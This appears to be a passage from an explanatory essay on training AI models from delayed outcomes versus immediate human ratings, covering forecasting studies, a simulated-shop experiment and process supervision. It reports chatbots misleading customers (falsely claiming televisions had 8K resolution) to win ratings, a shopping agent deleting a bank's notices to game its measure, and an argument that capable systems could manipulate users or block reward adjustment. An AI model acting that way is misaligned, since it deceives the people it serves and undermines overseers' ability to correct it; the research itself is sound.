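In the January 2026 study *Future-as-Label*, Turtel and colleagues trained a larger model on only 5,120 questions. Training improved the model's Brier score by 27% on Metaculus questions and by about 19% on 500 questions generated in the same way as the training data. On the Metaculus questions, it also halved the calibration error, from 0.22 to 0.10. Calibration error is the typical gap between the probabilities a model gives and how often the events happen. If events that a model calls 80% likely happen 60% of the time,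 the gap for those forecasts is 0.2. On both sets of questions, the trained model beat an untrained model with seven times as many parameters. Averaging several forecasts from the original model brought little or no improvement, so the gain came from the training.

Both studies replayed past events. *FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead trained models on events that had not yet happened when the models made their forecasts. At 8:00 each evening, the system collected about 500 questions due to resolve the next day, such as whether the highest temperature in Dallas would be between 84 and 85°F. A model searched the web and gave a probability for each, and the system stored the forecasts and the searches behind them. At 8:30 the following evening, the system looked up the outcomes, scored the forecasts and used them to train the model. Han and colleagues ran this for eight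 days with three small models, all of which generally became more accurate and better calibrated.

On average, 36% of the questions had no outcome when the system looked for one, because a website was slow to publish it or the event had been postponed. Han and colleagues discarded these questions, so the models learned only from questions whose outcomes were available on time. They also let the models read prediction markets. A model could therefore have improved partly by learning to look up other people's forecasts, which would not help with a flagged input that nobody else had considered.

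### What the forecasting results leave open

Both studies by Turtel and colleagues have ties to Lightning Rod Labs, a company whose software generated many of the training questions. *Future-as-Label* was written entirely by the company's employees, and three of the 2025 study's five authors work there. The company has released the model and data from *Future-as-Label*, so others can check the result. *FutureWorld* comes from researchers at universities and a research academy in China.

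None of the three studies trained a second copy of the model on human forecasts, so we can't tell from them whether outcomes are better training data. A Polymarket price is a kind of human label, because traders set it before anyone knows the answer. On the questions in the 2025 study, the prices scored 0.151, far better than the trained model's 0.190 (lower is better). An outcome is a noisier label than a price. An event with a 70% chance is labelled either 1 or 0, so the model needs many similar events to learn that the probability was 0.7. A model trained to copy the market's prices might have learned faster.

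A model that only copies market prices can't learn anything the traders have missed. Turtel and colleagues simulated a one-share bet on every question and calculated that their model, which was trained on outcomes, would have made $52 on stakes of $433. Nearly all the profit came from questions on which the market was close to 50%. The profit suggests that outcomes can teach a model something that the human labels lack, although o1, which had no such training, would have made $39.

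The outcomes in all three studies also arrived fairly quickly. Those in *FutureWorld* took a day, and most of the *Future-as-Label* questions resolved within several weeks. A model trained on thousands of such questions may have learned how often conditions stay the same from one day to the next. That helps with predicting the temperature in Dallas, but it is a poor guide to whether a borrower will still be repaying in three years.

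### Feedback before and after the consequences

A fair comparison of the two kinds of label requires the same judge to rate the same advice twice, before and after seeing the outcome. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) came close to this with a simulated shop. A customer wants a product with a particular feature, such as a television with 8K resolution. A chatbot can see a table of three products with their prices and features, but the customer has to rely on what the chatbot says. The customer then buys one of the products or nothing.

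In one version, a judge rated the chatbot as soon as the conversation ended. This resembles the usual way of training chatbots on people's ratings, known as reinforcement learning from human feedback. In the other, the judge first learned whether the product had the feature the customer wanted. The researchers trained chatbots on 10,000 comparisons from each task and tested them on 1,200 further cases. They measured how well the customer really did:

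- 0 for buying nothing
- −1 for buying a product without the required feature
- otherwise, the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price the customer paid, so someone who paid $1,000 when $800 would have been enough scores 0.8

When the judge gave ratings immediately, the ratings rose throughout training while the customers' results got steadily worse. The average result fell below zero, meaning that customers would have done better to leave the shop. When the judge saw the consequences first, ratings and results rose together, and the average result ended above zero. In one example, none of the televisions had 8K resolution, but the chatbot trained on immediate ratings said that two did. The chatbot trained on later ratings correctly said that none did. The pattern was similar for restaurant recommendations and advice on courses. The researchers report that real people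 also got better results from the chatbot trained on later ratings and were more satisfied with it.

Liang and colleagues explain this by noting that a judge who rates advice immediately has to predict how the purchase will turn out, and the chatbot can influence that prediction by exaggerating. Once the judge has seen the television, the chatbot can't mislead them about its resolution. This is a small-scale version of the problem with the camera in the vault, and waiting solves it here because the chatbot can't change the television.

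The training, however, used no real customers or televisions. One language model simulated the customer, the judge and the world, and it generated the consequences within moments, so nobody had to wait. The comparison is clean because the same judge rated both versions and only the timing of the rating changed. Liang and colleagues argue that simulated consequences help even if they contain errors, as long as the chatbot's advice can't affect those errors. That removes an incentive to mislead people, but it doesn't provide facts that the simulator lacks. If an alarm has gone off because a model misinterprets a new kind of payment, a simulation by the same model will probably misinterpret it in the same way.

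In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026) had eight volunteers rate chatbot advice twice. For two weeks, a browser extension asked the volunteers to rate conversations with a chatbot on subjects such as travel and shopping. It then watched for a related event, such as a booking confirmation in their email, and asked whether they would change the rating. The volunteers gave 71 second ratings. Their trust in the advice changed more often than would be likely by chance (p = 0.045), mostly downward. The volunteers said this was because they had checked other sources or looked at their options again.

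This fits the results from the simulated shop, but it is weak evidence. The extension covered six qualities of the advice. If the researchers tested each one separately and nothing had changed, they would still have about a 24% chance of finding at least one result this strong. A booking email also doesn't prove that somebody followed the chatbot's advice. Nobody has yet trained a model on these ratings, so we don't know whether doing so would improve its advice.

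### Whether to reward results or methods

Researchers disagree about whether outcomes should be the reward. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), David Silver and Richard Sutton, two leading reinforcement learning researchers, argue that a system rewarded for what experts approve in advance can't discover a good strategy that the experts fail to appreciate. They think rewards should come from consequences instead, including reports from people who have experienced the result. For example, someone who has eaten a cake can judge the recipe better than an expert who has only read it. The results from the simulated shop support this argument, since immediate ratings made the chatbots worse at their job.

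Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun, of the research organisation Ought, argued for the opposite approach in *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* (2022). They want people to supervise the steps a system takes to reach its answer. For many important questions, good data on outcomes is scarce or arrives too late. Where such data exists, a capable system trained on it may learn to game the measure, as the shopping agent does when it deletes the bank's notices. A reviewer who reads the list of the agent's actions will see the deletions and can object before any customer loses money.

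Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, raised a similar objection in a reply to Silver and Sutton, who suggest that users' feedback could adjust the reward if it began to produce unwelcome behaviour. He argues that a capable system would then have a reason to manipulate the users or prevent the adjustment. His objection is about systems more capable than a card-fraud model, but it applies to any outcome label that the system can influence.

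Supporters of outcome labels reasonably reply that approval of a method is only another human label. Han and colleagues criticise a rival forecasting system that rewards models for how well their reasoning meets a set of written standards. They say this rewards something other than the accurate forecasts people want. A model can consult good sources, consider both sides and still be wrong every time. Process supervision also needs a reviewer who understands the steps, and flagged inputs often need an outcome label because no such reviewer exists.

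In 2022, Jonathan Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind compared the two kinds of training data by training language models on school mathematics problems. Models rewarded only for the final answer got about as many answers right as models that received feedback on every step, but they more often reached a right answer by faulty reasoning. This may not matter if the questions stay the same, but it matters a great deal when they change, because a method that happened to work on the old questions may fail on the new ones. The gibberish in the outcome-trained forecaster's answers is a cruder example of the same problem.

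An operator can use each approach where the other is weak. Suppose a bank has 1,000 agent payments with good recorded outcomes, and reviewers read what the agents did. They object to 20, find nothing wrong with 680 and can't follow the other 300. The bank can investigate the 20 and keep them out of its training data. It can train on the remaining 980, noting that 300 of the labels depend entirely on the recorded outcome. This wouldn't catch an agent whose misconduct nobody can recognise, and an agent trained repeatedly on the cases that pass could gradually learn to make its steps look harmless. It would still catch the deleted notices, which the dispute file alone wouldn't reveal.

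### Whether the repair holds for cases that could not wait

A bank can collect outcome labels only for the flagged cases it was willing to let through, such as $200 purchases. A model retrained on those labels may not be reliable for a $10 million transfer, because the signs that separate fraud from honest use may differ between small purchases and large transfers. For example, the model may have learned that an order is probably genuine if the goods go to the cardholder's home, but a transfer has no delivery address.

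Nobody seems to have directly compared late outcomes with human labels as training data. The closest evidence comes from research on easy-to-hard generalization, in which researchers train a model on questions people can answer and hope it will also do well on questions they can't. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested several such methods, along with others that use no labels, in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*. In their main easy-to-hard method, they trained a probe on a language model's internal state, using simple statements about which of two numbers is larger. They then checked whether the probe could recognise truth in harder material. They knew the right answers to the harder questions, so they could measure how often the probe was wrong.

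The results depended heavily on the material and the model. In distinguishing malicious computer commands from safe ones, the probe had an AUC of 0.87 with a 70-billion-parameter model, but only 0.67 with an 8-billion-parameter model. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

Other features of the text often misled the methods. When the researchers added a remark that somebody agreed with one of two solutions to a mathematics problem, choosing which solution at random, most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. On statements by politicians and other public figures, almost every method's predictions matched the speaker's political leaning more closely than the truth, even when the question was about truth. The predictions were about as confident on political opinions, which have no correct answer, as on mathematics. Combining the probe with methods that need no labels helped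 in some tests, but no technique did well on all of them.

Canavan and colleagues tested transfer from easy questions to hard ones. This differs from transfer from quick outcomes to slow ones or from small losses to large ones, because a slow case can be easy and a dangerous case can look much like a harmless one. A bank might do better than these results suggest, because a $200 purchase resembles a large transfer more than a comparison of two numbers resembles a malicious command. It might also do worse, because the test used a fixed set of commands, while criminals can look for large payments that the bank's model gets wrong.

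Canavan and colleagues are most worried that such failures will go unnoticed. People use these methods where they have no correct labels, so they can't check directly whether the method still works. A bank can get some warning by using the cases that did receive outcomes to test its model on payments unlike those it was trained on. For example, it could train a model only on payments below $50 and test it on larger ones. If 80% of the alerts are correct for payments between $50 and $100, but only 55% for those between $150 and $200, the model's alerts are already becoming less reliable at amounts far below $10 million.

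The bank could test for slow outcomes in the same way, by training on frauds that cardholders reported within ten days and testing on those reported after two months. A forecasting company could train a model on questions that resolve within a week, then wait to see how it does on questions that take six months.

If the model does badly in such a test, the bank has good reason not to trust it on the cases that couldn't wait. Doing well is weaker evidence that the model can be trusted on them, because people who attempt a $10 million fraud may work quite differently from those who steal $200. The bank should therefore set its alarm to compare each new payment with the payments whose outcomes it has seen, so that a $10 million transfer still sets off the alarm after the retraining, however confident the model has become.
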